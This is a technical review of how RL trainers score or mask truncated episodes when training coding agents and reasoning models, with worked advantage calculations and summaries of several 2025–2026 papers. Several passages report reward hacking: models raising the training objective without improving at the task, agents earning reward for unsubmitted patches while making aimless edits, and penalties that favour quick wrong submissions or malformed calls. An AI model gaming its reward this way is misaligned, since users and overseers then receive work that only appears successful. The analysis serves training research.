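| Treatment | Threshold before | Threshold after 40 attempts stall |
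|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score −1 | None, submitting is always better | None |
| Masked, baseline from finished episodes only | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Masked, baseline counts them as 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Masked, baseline counts them as −1 | 0.10 | None |

If the baseline uses only finished episodes, it rises when bad attempts stall. At first, the update discourages submitting work with less than a 37.5% chance of success. Once the bad attempts stall, that threshold rises to 75%, so the update also discourages submitting work that would often have succeeded.

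Counting truncated episodes as 0 in the baseline prevents this escalation, but the threshold of 0.30 still leaves some reason to stall. Stalling selectively also raises $q$, which the $p\,\nabla q$ term rewards, so the positive coefficient $(1-p)q$ doesn't rule out stalling. Counting truncated episodes as −1 is self-correcting in this example, because as more episodes stall, the baseline falls until even a wrong submission scores above it.

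When truncated episodes score 0, an agent that can't solve the task earns the same whether it submits or stalls, so the reward gives it no incentive to save the remaining turns. A negative score for truncation creates that incentive, as does a soft overlong penalty, which deducts more as an episode nears its limit. The risk is that the agent submits too early. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success if it submits now. If it continues, it has a 50% chance of solving the task, a 20% chance of submitting a wrong patch and a 30% chance of truncation. With a truncation score of 0, continuing is worth 0.5 and submitting now is worth 0.3. With a score of −1, continuing is worth only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the update favors submitting the weaker patch.

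### Skywork-OR1's masking experiment

He et al. compared three of these treatments by scoring truncated responses 0, masking them before the baseline, or masking them after it. They started each run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that already produced long reasoning, and limited responses to 8K tokens. Each batch had 256 problems with 16 responses per problem. At the start of their main run with this limit, about 40% of responses were truncated. This suggests that $p$ was about 0.6, in which case masking after the baseline should have kept about 40% of the pressure to finish.

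| | Score 0 | Masked after the baseline | Masked before the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted coefficient of $\nabla p$ | $q$ | $0.4\,q$ | 0 |
| Truncation rate | Fell | Fell more slowly | Rose |
| Accuracy over all responses | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Accuracy of finished responses | Fell sharply at first | Fell sharply at first | Rose |

The order matches the coefficients. Masking before the baseline also improved finished responses at the expense of overall accuracy. He et al. say this appears to be a form of reward hacking, in which the model raised its training objective without getting better at the task.

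With a zero coefficient, truncation may or may not rise, depending on whether the changes that improve finished responses also make finishing less likely. But the gradient implies that two of the observations should occur together. A small step in a direction $g$ changes $q$ in proportion to $\nabla q \cdot g$ and overall accuracy in proportion to $\nabla J \cdot g$.

- With score 0, $g$ is $\nabla J$, so the change in $q$ has the sign of $\nabla q \cdot \nabla J$.
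- With masking before the baseline, $g$ is $p\,\nabla q$, so the change in overall accuracy also has the sign of $\nabla q \cdot \nabla J$.

If score 0 makes finished responses worse, masking before the baseline must make overall accuracy worse. He et al. observed both effects. The argument is exact only for one task, a small step and the same starting weights, so it shows that the two results are consistent but does not prove what caused them.

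The early drop in accuracy on finished responses may also occur because the model starts to finish more of its responses to hard problems. Suppose it finishes 90% of its responses to an easy problem, and 80% of those are correct, while it finishes 30% of its responses to a hard problem, and 30% of those are correct. Pooled accuracy on finished responses is 67.5%. If the model then finishes 70% of its responses to the hard problem, and the same share of those are correct, pooled accuracy drops to 58%, but overall accuracy rises from 40.5% to 46.5%. Average accuracy on an agent's finished episodes can fall in the same way when the agent starts to finish harder tasks.

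The masks brought no lasting benefit, and He and colleagues used none in their final recipe. On AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, all three treatments reached the same accuracy with 32K tokens allowed at evaluation. Score 0 produced shorter answers. In the main run, the first training stage with score 0 reduced the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 at comparable accuracy. Later stages with longer limits increased both length and accuracy, so the early pressure to finish hadn't permanently limited the model.

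He and colleagues suggest that masking before the baseline may have failed to help because it left fewer responses to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training failures, describes an extreme case in which many good responses reached the cap, so masking discarded most of the batch and the reward stopped improving. The remedy was to raise the cap.

Masking truncated episodes before computing the baseline can leave many more groups without a gradient than scoring them 0. Suppose an agent finishes a quarter of its episodes and solves half of those. With eight episodes per group and a score of 0 for truncation, about 66% of groups contain different rewards and so produce a gradient. With masking, a group needs at least one solved episode and one wrong submission, which happens in only about 41% of groups.

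In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the fraction of truncated responses that the trainer masks at random. They trained models on programming problems answered in one response, with truncated responses counted in the baseline. If the masked fraction is $m$, the same calculation gives a coefficient of $q(1-mp)$, so more masking should weaken the pressure to finish. In their runs, higher masking rates did make responses grow faster and settle closer to the limit.

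The size of the effect matches the prediction less well. If 90% of responses finish, masking 30% of the truncated ones should reduce the coefficient by 27%, and masking all of them should reduce it by 90%. But Li and colleagues found that responses grew about as fast with 30% masking as with complete masking. Their partial version also did not mask responses that ended in repeated text, so the two settings differed in more than the masking rate.

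These experiments used single responses, not agents. An agent has a separate submit action, and training might change the probability of that action more easily than the length of a chain of reasoning. The results for agents are mixed. In SWE-Master, training collapsed after masking, while in Geng and colleagues' experiments the unmasked run collapsed.

### What the formulas leave out

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups where success is rare. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of +2.65, while four successes get +1 each. If truncated episodes score 0, a task can look hard simply because its solutions are long, and its few short solutions then get large advantages.

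Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, found this scaling harmful when they used truncation to shorten a model's reasoning. They gave every response over the limit a reward of 0 and compared scaling within each group with scaling across the whole batch. Both versions shortened the responses, but accuracy kept falling with group scaling. With batch scaling, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended up about 3% higher at a similar length. Their full method, which also changed the clipping and problem selection, cut length by more than 70% without losing accuracy. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adopts the same reward to shorten reasoning, so the pressure on $p$ is intentional in both papers.

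Averaging the loss within each episode adds a separate bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that each token in a long response then counts for less than one in a short response, so training favors shorter responses among correct answers and longer ones among wrong answers. If a truncated episode contains 12,000 agent tokens and a solved one 6,000, each token in the truncated episode has half the weight. The longest episodes therefore receive the weakest penalty per token. He et al. avoid this by averaging over all tokens in the batch.

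The formulas also describe only the expected direction of one small update. They predict that score 0 should increase $pq$, and in Geng and colleagues' unmasked run the mean reward did rise at first, from 0.339 to 0.573. It then fell to 0.078, while the truncation rate increased from 29% to 39%. Each turn became much shorter, but the agent used almost all of its 50 turns and didn't submit sooner. The formulas don't separate the length of turns from their number because they use a single probability of finishing.

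## Scoring truncated episodes zero or negative

A trainer that keeps truncated episodes in the update has to give them a score. This is usually 0, the same as for a wrong patch, but some trainers give a negative score. Others deduct reward gradually as an episode gets longer, starting before the agent reaches the limit.

### Why truncation can count as failure

A deployed agent also has a finite context window, and its tokens cost money. A user who asked for a bug fix gains little from an agent that is still reading files when its budget runs out. If training and evaluation use the same limits and both count an unfinished attempt as a failure, scoring truncated episodes 0 makes the average training reward an estimate of the success rate at evaluation.

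Training and evaluation can score truncated episodes differently. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limited coding agents to 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, both in training and when evaluating them on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. An agent that reached a limit without submitting scored 0 in training, but in evaluation the tests ran on the files it left, so a correct fix passed even if the agent hadn't submitted it.

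The other argument is that training must penalize loops. Golubev and colleagues found that their overlong episodes often came from agents stuck in a loop, and the update can discourage looping only if it includes those episodes.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, apply this reasoning to only some of their tasks. They train one model on bug repair, feature development, terminal work and office tasks, such as finding conflicts between scheduled jobs. The office tasks rarely need a long interaction, so an agent that overruns may be repeating calls or producing invalid output, and the episode scores 0. When the reward on these tasks kept collapsing, they cut the step limit from 150 to 50 and the token limit from 128K to 64K, made the grading stricter, and ended an episode with a score of 0 at the first malformed tool call. The run then stayed stable from training step 170 to 270.

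The Arctic-SWE developers tested a strict zero by training repeatedly on 160 tasks that their model could already solve at least some of the time, to see whether the agent kept what it learned. With a public training recipe that didn't penalize malformed calls, performance rose to about 70% and had collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. They then required an explicit submission and gave an immediate 0 for invalid formats, duplicate calls and exhausted budgets. With these changes, performance levelled off at 74.5% and began to collapse at pass 42.

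Both repairs changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of the truncation score. But they show that training can stay stable with that score at 0. The final Arctic-SWE method kept the rule, added a check on the model's raw output, and fixed several faults in the software that generates episodes. It averaged 95.8% over passes 200 to 230.

### What a zero does to unfinished work

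If another episode in the group succeeds, scoring a truncated episode 0 gives all of its steps a negative advantage, including a correct diagnosis or a half-written fix.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection for maths problems. It argues that sound reasoning can lose reward just because it is long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Golubev and colleagues use the paper's method, an extension of GRPO also called DAPO, for their coding agent.

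Good steps in truncated episodes often occur in successful ones too, and those push the other way. Take the group of eight from the previous section, with three solved episodes, two wrong submissions and three truncated episodes. Suppose that all three truncated agents reproduced the bug before editing, and that neither of the agents with a wrong patch did. Adding up the advantages of the episodes that contain this step gives a rough measure of the net push on it:

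| Episodes that reproduced the bug | Net push, truncation scored 0 | Net push, truncation scored −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 solved, 3 truncated | +1.55 | 0 |
| 2 solved, 3 truncated | +0.26 | −1.15 |
| 1 solved, 3 truncated | −1.03 | −2.31 |

If truncated episodes score 0, the update still encourages the step as long as at least two of the successful agents took it, but if they score −1, the update doesn't encourage it even when every successful agent took it. The objection to scoring truncation as failure is therefore much stronger for −1 than for 0, and it grows with the share of truncated episodes that contain good work.

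In *SWE-Master*, about a quarter of the truncated episodes held a correct patch. *SWE-Master* attributes a falling training reward and eventual collapse to scoring truncated episodes zero, although the comparison it reports is between forced submission and masking.

### A group in which every agent fails

Now suppose that none of the eight agents solves the task. Five submit a wrong patch and three run out of turns.

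| Score for truncation | Wrong submission (5) | Truncated (3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| −0.1 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| −1, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| −0.1, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.04 | −0.06 |

Suppose the agent submits wrong patches in five of a group's eight episodes, each scoring 0, and the other three episodes are truncated. If truncation also scores 0, all eight rewards are equal and the group produces no gradient. If truncation scores −1, the update makes every token in the five wrong patches more likely. All these patches have in common is that the agent submitted them, so the update teaches the agent only to submit something.

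A milder penalty doesn't help if the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rewards in this group take only two values, so the division makes the difference between them the same size whether it was originally 1 or 0.1. To keep a small penalty small, the trainer has to leave out the division.

Such groups can be common. Suppose an agent never solves a task but submits an answer in 80% of its attempts. About 83% of groups of eight attempts will then contain both a wrong submission and a truncated episode. In the Arctic-SWE run on unmodified data, 35% of early episodes belonged to groups with no success. Zhang and colleagues screened feature-development tasks with eight attempts each, and 82.7% of the tasks had no successful attempt. A negative score for truncation would give many of these groups a gradient that favors submission but carries no information about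 how to fix the bug.

Rewarding episodes that end without a submission could be useful early in training if the agent rarely submits, since it would otherwise almost never earn a reward. Once most episodes end in a submission, it does more harm.

Dropping groups without a correct answer, as Yu and colleagues do, removes the worst cases but not the whole problem. When truncated episodes score −1, a wrong submission gets a positive advantage whenever the group has more truncated episodes than solved ones. For example, if one agent solves the task, four submit a wrong patch and three run out of turns, each wrong patch still gets an advantage of +0.38.

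Masking truncated episodes after including their negative scores in the mean, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* does, doesn't help here either. In a group with no success, only the wrong submissions remain in the loss, and they all have positive advantages.

Golubev and colleagues note that a binary reward for success already encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", and to act confidently even when a solution is unlikely. A score of −1 for truncation strengthens this incentive. In deployment, though, a person has to review the patch and might prefer an agent that admits it has no solution. Golubev and colleagues suggest training the agent to state its confidence, or using the uncertainty in its output to decide when to abstain.

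### DAPO's soft overlong penalty

A fixed score for truncation treats a response that finishes just before the limit the same as a short one. The soft overlong penalty in DAPO adds a deduction that grows over the last stretch before the limit. For a response of $n$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - n}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < n \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & n > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

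where $L_{\max}$ is the hard limit and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the length of the stretch in which the penalty applies. Yu and colleagues set them to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, so the penalty starts at 16,384. They add it to a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else:

| Response | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at 16,384 tokens | 0 | +1 | −1 |
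| Finishes at 18,432 tokens | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Finishes at 20,480 tokens | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Cut off by the limit, no answer | −1 | – | −2 |

The penalty leaves the drop in reward at the limit unchanged. A response that gives the right answer with its last allowed token scores 0, while one cut off just before the answer scores −2. Without the penalty, the scores would be +1 and −1, also a gap of 2. But the penalty gradually lowers the reward as a response approaches the limit, so a correct response of 17,000 tokens scores higher than a correct one of 20,000.

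Yu and colleagues tested the parts of DAPO by adding them one at a time to plain GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model without earlier training on long reasoning, and measured its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths problems, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41% |
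| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dropping groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The step that added the penalty gained three points, or about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The gain might have been different if the changes had been made in another order, because the penalty was tested only on top of the two earlier ones. If the filter stayed on, it excluded truncated responses from the loss, so the penalty would have acted directly only on responses that finished within the last 4,096 tokens. The result is also weak evidence about agents, because the test used single responses to maths problems.

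### Counting turns instead of tokens

Golubev and colleagues adapted the penalty for their coding agent at Nebius. They count turns instead of tokens, because an agent's work consists of turns. This also means that the agent doesn't pay directly for long tool outputs, which make up most of its history. For an episode of $n$ turns,

$$R_{\text{length}}(n) = \begin{cases} 0 & n < L_{\text{thr}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{thr}} - n}{T_{\max} - L_{\text{thr}}} & n \ge L_{\text{thr}} \end{cases}$$

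where $L_{\text{thr}}$ is the turn at which the penalty begins and $T_{\max}$ is the turn limit. They add it to a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

For example, with a threshold of 40 turns and a maximum of 80, an agent that solves the task on turn 60 gets 0.5. One that solves it on turn 80 gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that submits a wrong patch on turn 20. If one agent in a group of ten solves the task on turn 80 and the other nine submit wrong patches before turn 40, all ten rewards are 0, and the group contributes no gradient even though one solution was correct.

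The same penalty is milder in DAPO because correct answers there earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. A correct answer at the length limit still scores 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. In a trainer with rewards of 1 and 0, the same formula would double the penalty's weight relative to the gap between correct and wrong answers.

The penalty also changes when it is worth continuing. Suppose an agent could submit a useless patch on turn 20 and score 0, or continue to turn $n$ and solve the task with probability $r$. Continuing has an expected reward of $r$ minus the penalty, so it is better only if

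$$r > \frac{n - L_{\text{thr}}}{T_{\max} - L_{\text{thr}}}$$

In the illustration, an agent that needs until turn 60 to finish should continue only if its chance of success is above 50%. If it needs all 80 turns, even certain success is worth no more than submitting the useless patch. At evaluation, continuing would be better whenever it offered any chance of success.

Golubev and colleagues used settings that were stricter at the start of an episode. The threshold was 10 turns throughout training, and the maximum was 40 turns in the first stage and 80 in the second. The table gives the reward for a successful episode, and a failure of the same length scores 1 less.

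| Success on turn | Illustration (40 to 80) | Stage one (10 to 40) | Stage two (10 to 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.5 | – | 0.29 |
| 80 | 0 | – | 0 |

Raising the maximum therefore also weakened the penalty. Each turn after the tenth reduced the reward by 0.033 in stage one and 0.014 in stage two, so the reward for a success on turn 40 rose from 0 to 0.57.

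An episode that reached the turn limit without a solution scored −1, so groups with no success could have the problem described above. A wrong patch submitted by turn 10 scored 0, which was better than any longer failure. Golubev and colleagues drop episodes with zero advantage, but their description suggests that they do this after adding the penalty. If so, differences in length give the failed episodes nonzero advantages, so these groups stay in the batch and training on them favors quick failures.

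### The Nebius training run

Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model that often misformatted its commands. They ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of GitHub issues, and fine-tuned it on the 6,548 episodes that passed the tests. The loss excluded any turn that had caused a formatting error.

Reinforcement learning followed in two stages, with ten episodes per task. The first used a context of 65k tokens. The second began when the score started to level off. It doubled the context to 131k tokens and the maximum number of turns to 80, and narrowed the training set to 2,028 tasks by removing those the agent usually solved and those it had never solved.

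| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After stage one (65k) | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After stage two (131k) | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Most of the gain came in stage one. Stage two added 3.3 points on SWE-benchVerified, but the score on the SWE-rebench tasks, which were not in the training set, hardly changed. The standard errors there are 0.8 to 1.6 points. Golubev and colleagues evaluated the stage-one model with 65k tokens of context and the final model with 131k, so some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from the longer context during evaluation.

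During stage two, the average number of steps rose considerably, and so did the number of episodes that ended with a submission. Longer episodes can thus be a sign that the agent is finishing harder tasks. They could also reflect the higher limit, the weaker penalty per turn or the harder training set, all of which changed at the same time.

The run shows that an agent can learn well with a length penalty, but there is no matching run without the penalty to isolate its effect.

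### Tests and choices in agent papers from 2026

No agent paper from 2026 appears to compare a score of 0, a negative score and a graded penalty for truncation with everything else held fixed. The closest is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who trained their 4-billion-parameter Arctic-SWE agent on 3,606 coding tasks with and without a length penalty. They evaluated each run on SWE-bench Verified every 50 updates:

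| Length penalty | Mean score over ten checkpoints |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9% |
| On input tokens and turns | 45.4% |
| On input tokens, output tokens and turns | 42.6% |

The averages don't show how much the score changed during training. With a penalty, the score reached a higher early peak than without one, 60.0% at update 250, but fell to 20.3% by update 350. When the penalty also covered output tokens, the score had fallen to 8.4% at update 500. Stopping the experiment at update 250 would have made the penalty look helpful.

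Each setting was run only once, but Liu and colleagues estimate that runs normally vary by about two points, far less than these differences. The penalties also applied to every episode, so the experiment tests the effect of penalizing length in general and not only the treatment of truncated episodes.

One possible cause of the collapse is that a length penalty punishes early failure less than late failure. In the runs with length penalties, a malformed call had a base score of 0. Suppose the penalty is half the fraction of the budget used. An agent that breaks the format on turn 2 of 100 then scores −0.01, while one that makes a real attempt for all 100 turns and fails scores −0.5. On a task that no agent solves, the update favors the broken format. Liu and colleagues describe this danger, and in the later runs they give some invalid endings a score of −1 to prevent it.

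Their later rule scores invalid output −1, whether it is a malformed call, an incorrectly worded submission command or a single response cut off halfway. An agent that runs out of turns, total tokens or time normally scores 0, because they argue that it made a real attempt and that penalizing it further would discourage exploration. With this rule, better training data and no length penalty, the same model rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. An earlier run that scored both kinds of ending 0 reached 62.0%, but its training data differed, so the comparison can't show whether the −1 helped.

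For coding and terminal tasks, Zhang and colleagues instead run the tests on whatever the agent has produced when it exceeds its budget, and multiply the result by 0.8. This penalty is milder than SWE-Master's half reward. If the other seven agents in a group all submit a correct patch, an agent that exceeds its budget with a correct patch gets an advantage of −0.2, compared with −0.5 under the half reward. Neither penalty gives an agent with a wrong patch a reason to stop early, because its reward is 0 whether or not it exceeds its budget.

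*RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to behave safely, gives a fixed score of −0.5 to any episode that runs out of tokens, because its judge can't assess an incomplete episode reliably. The judge scores complete episodes against a rubric, and a complete episode loses 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning. If the rubric gives such an episode 0, its total is −0.6, which is lower than the score for running out of tokens. A trainer who uses several penalties should check whether a truncated episode can score higher than a complete one.

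| Training method | Score when the budget runs out |
|---|---|
| Arctic-SWE | 0 |
| Maco-RL, office tasks | 0 |
| Maco-RL, coding and terminal tasks | 0.8 × test result |
| SWE-Master | 0.5 × test result |
| RUBAS | −0.5 |

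## Leaving truncated episodes out of the loss

A trainer who doesn't trust any score for a truncated episode can leave it out of the update. The loss is then zero on every token the agent wrote in that episode, so the update doesn't penalize the steps that led to a half-finished fix. But it also doesn't penalize an agent for spending its last thirty turns running one failing command.

### Implementing the mask

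The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify the truncated episodes.
2. Compute the advantages, with or without those episodes in the baseline.
3. Multiply the loss of each truncated episode by zero.
4. Divide the total loss by a number of tokens, which may or may not include the masked ones.

The recorded stop reason is a safer way to identify truncated episodes than their length, because an agent can submit on its last allowed turn. The trainer also has to choose between overlong filtering, which keeps episodes that run out of turns in the loss, and compact filtering, which Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) introduced and which leaves them out. Compact filtering is off by default in rLLM's *agent execution engine*, part of the framework used to train DeepSWE, so it is easy to leave off by accident. DeepSWE's trainer handles test-suite timeouts separately, scoring the episode 0 if the tests take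 more than five minutes after the agent submits.

The second step determines how much pressure to finish remains. As calculated earlier, removing truncated episodes before computing the baseline leaves none, while counting them as 0 and then masking them keeps a fraction equal to the truncation rate. The difference is largest in a group where one agent solves the task and seven run out of turns. If the trainer removes the seven first, the solved episode has no others to be compared with and provides no signal. If the trainer counts the seven as 0 and then masks them, the solved episode gets an advantage of +0.875 (without dividing by the standard deviation), and no episode with a negative advantage enters the loss.

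The third and fourth steps fit in one formula, shown here without clipping:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_i m_i\,\hat{A}^{(i)}\sum_u M_{i,u}\,\rho_{i,u}$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for a truncated episode and 1 for any other, $M_{i,u}$ is the usual mask that hides tool output, and $D$ is the denominator. Suppose five agents finish after writing 6,000 tokens each, and three are cut off after writing 12,000 each:

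| Denominator | Value of $D$ | Weight of a token in a finished episode, relative to the second row |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens in all eight episodes | 66,000 | 0.45 |
| Agent tokens in the five finished episodes | 30,000 | 1 |
| Fixed constant | Set in advance | Doesn't depend on truncation |

If the masked tokens stay in a denominator that covers the whole batch, the update shrinks whenever the truncation rate rises, much like lowering the learning rate. If the trainer computes the denominator separately for each task, as in the formula in *DAPO*, keeping the masked tokens also changes the balance between tasks. Tasks with many truncated episodes, which are often the harder ones, then count for less than tasks on which every episode finishes.

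With the second option, the trainer must skip any batch or group whose episodes are all truncated, because the denominator would be zero. DeepSWE's trainer and *SWE-Master* both divide by a fixed constant, which avoids these problems.

### Sound reasoning that runs too long

*DAPO*, which trained a model on maths problems, made the first argument for masking: a flat −1 for truncation punishes sound reasoning for its length. It reports that masking truncated responses made training much more stable. Masking was the only change from plain GRPO in the step that raised accuracy from 30% to 36%, so that comparison is fairly clean, though it covers one model and one length limit.

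DAPO's best run may not have used overlong filtering. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze quotes the documentation of verl, the framework DAPO's developers used. According to that documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without the filter because it was "somehow overlapping" with the soft overlong penalty. DAPO's results support masking over a flat −1, but they don't show that masking still helps once the reward includes a graded penalty.

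DAPO also gives a reason to keep some long responses in the loss. It reports that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, and that averaging the loss within each response penalizes these patterns too weakly, which is one of its reasons for giving every token equal weight. But overlong filtering removes from the loss any response that repeats itself until it reaches the cap, so the new weighting can't penalize that response while the filter is on.

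### Correct patches that the agent never submitted

Together AI and Agentica developed DeepSWE from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They did not first fine-tune the model on example episodes. They used about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments, and ran eight episodes per task. Training took six days on 64 H100 GPUs and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23% to 42.2%.

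The evaluation allowed 64K tokens of context and 100 turns. The training command in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* is labeled "Train with 16K context", so training may have used a much lower token limit. At the earlier estimate of 650 tokens per turn, an agent would fill 16K in about 25 turns. If the final run used that limit, the mask may have removed many episodes from the loss.

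DeepSWE's compact filtering used a 20-minute timeout. In a comparison on the smaller Qwen3-14B, Together AI found that the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The comparison masks context overflows, turn limits and timeouts together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each. Some of the benefit could have come from removing infrastructure faults, since a slow environment can also cause a timeout. Each training step started 512 containers at once, and the load from parallel experiments had crashed Docker, the container software, before the developers moved to a different system.

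Together AI attributes the collapse mainly to rewarding correct patches that the agent never submits. An agent may fix the bug within ten turns without realizing it, then edit unrelated files until it hits a limit. If the tests still pass, rewarding the episode also reinforces the aimless edits. Together AI argues that this behavior builds up, and that rewarding only deliberate submissions teaches the agent to test its work until it is confident.

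This explanation only makes sense if the unfiltered run graded the files as they stood at the cutoff. Together AI doesn't say so directly, but it describes the reward as 1 for a patch that passes the tests, without mentioning submission, whereas its description of the validation score requires the agent to submit. The unfiltered run therefore probably did reward unsubmitted patches. If so, the comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to score every truncated episode 0. That would also stop the agent from earning reward for a patch it never submitted.

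Suppose that in a group of eight agents, two submit a correct patch and five submit a wrong one. The eighth fixes the bug by turn 10 but continues aimlessly until it is cut off at turn 100, with a patch that still passes. DeepSWE's trainer subtracts the mean reward of the other seven agents from each agent's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If it grades the patch at the cutoff, all 100 turns get an advantage of +0.71. A score of 0 gives them −0.29, which discourages the 90 aimless turns but also the ten useful ones, while masking leaves all 100 turns out of the loss.

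The treatments also differ in how strongly they push the agent to finish. An estimate is possible from *SWE-Master*'s early figures, with about 20% of episodes truncated and 24.3% of those already solved. The mean reward started at about 0.35, which implies that finished episodes earned about 0.4 on average. The formulas from the section on episode length then give these coefficients for the pressure to finish:

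| Treatment of truncated episodes | Learns from unsubmitted correct patches | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Graded in full, no mask | Yes | 0.16 |
| Graded at half value, no mask | Yes, at half strength | 0.28 |
| Masked, graded reward counted in the baseline | No | 0.03 |
| Masked, counted as 0 in the baseline | No | 0.08 |
| Scored 0, no mask | No | 0.40 |

Masking and scoring 0 both remove the reward for unsubmitted patches, but scoring 0 gives the agent a push to submit that is five times as strong as the push from the stronger form of masking. If unsubmitted patches were the only problem in DeepSWE's unfiltered run, scoring 0 might have worked at least as well as masking.

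SWE-Master describes DeepSWE's rule as a reward of zero combined with a mask, which is the fourth row. The half reward creates about 3.5 times as much pressure to finish as that rule, which could help explain why SWE-Master's training collapsed with the mask but not with the half reward. The difference in pressure can't be the only reason, because SWE-Master also attributes a collapse to scoring truncated episodes 0 without a mask, which creates the most pressure.

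The SWE-Master developers' explanation is that earlier fine-tuning changed the outcome, and Together AI's attempts weakly support it. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that it had fine-tuned on episodes from Claude models, and none improved after 100 iterations. But it doesn't report whether compact filtering was on or whether the same runs would have improved without it.

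Together AI also credits compact filtering with shortening the agent's thinking. During one filtered run, the average response became shorter while the number of turns rose. There was no unfiltered run for comparison, and both changes have also happened without masking. The number of turns rose in SWE-Master's final run and in the Nebius run, neither of which masked truncated episodes. In Geng and colleagues' unmasked run, turns became much shorter even as the reward collapsed.

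### Loops that the update never sees

Golubev and colleagues observed that long episodes were often loops, and they argue against masking for this reason. They warn that removing these negative examples from the loss can make looping more common during training.

This can happen even though the trainer never rewards a loop. Suppose that after a failed test, an agent submits its patch 30% of the time, tries a new edit 30% of the time and reruns the same command 40% of the time. If submissions at this point usually fail, the update makes submitting less likely. The three probabilities must add up to one, so rerunning the command can become more likely. If rerunning usually leads to a truncated episode, masking truncated episodes removes the examples that would have lowered its probability.

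Golubev and colleagues don't report a run with masking to compare with their own. Truncation doesn't necessarily rise with masking. Geng and colleagues used masking after their baseline, and the truncation rate on one of their simulators fell from about 40% to 7%.

The Nebius developers' broader concern is that a hand-written filter breaks the algorithm's assumption that the training data comes from the model being trained. They ran into a related problem by accident when, midway through training, they upgraded the software that generates episodes and the new version silently turned on two settings that exclude unlikely tokens. Evaluation scores improved at first, then fell after 5–10 training iterations. Performance recovered once they restored the original sampling.

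The accident shows that a hidden mismatch can look like an improvement for a while. It isn't direct evidence against masking, because the new settings made the probability ratio $\rho$ wrong for the tokens in the loss, while a mask leaves those ratios correct and changes which episodes the trainer learns from.

### How the length limit changes the result

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems with and without overlong filtering. Qwen3-8B-Base had only been pre-trained, while Qwen3-8B had also been trained to follow instructions and reason. They tested maximum response lengths of 8k, 16k and 20k tokens. The wider study uses 128 problems per batch, eight responses per problem and six maths benchmarks.

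With an 8k limit, the filter helped substantially, and responses became shorter. With a 20k limit, it made little difference to accuracy, and the filtered model wrote longer responses than the unfiltered one.

They attribute this to the two limits cutting off different kinds of responses. At 8k, many truncated responses contain normal reasoning that needs more room to finish. At 20k, more of them are repetitive or fail to stop, so the filter protects less sound reasoning. An agent's limits probably work similarly. A tight turn limit cuts off more half-finished fixes, while a generous one mostly cuts off agents that are stuck.

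These results seem to contradict Skywork-OR1's experiment, in which masking truncated responses before computing the baseline at an 8K limit lowered overall accuracy and increased truncation. The experiments started from different models, and their unfiltered runs probably rewarded truncated responses differently. In Skywork-OR1, a truncated response scored 0. Liu and colleagues describe weaker models that give the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the limit, and their rule-based grader gives such a response a reward of 1.

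This is the maths equivalent of DeepSWE's unsubmitted patch. In both experiments, a model in the unfiltered run could earn reward for work it never properly finished, so some of the filter's benefit may have come from removing that reward. Neither experiment tests whether scoring truncated responses 0 would have worked just as well.

Liu and colleagues also measured repetition directly. They searched each truncated response backward from the cutoff for repeated text and counted the response as a loop if they found enough. When they trained the instruction-tuned model without the filter, loops made up a growing share of the truncated responses. With the filter, that share fell and stayed low.

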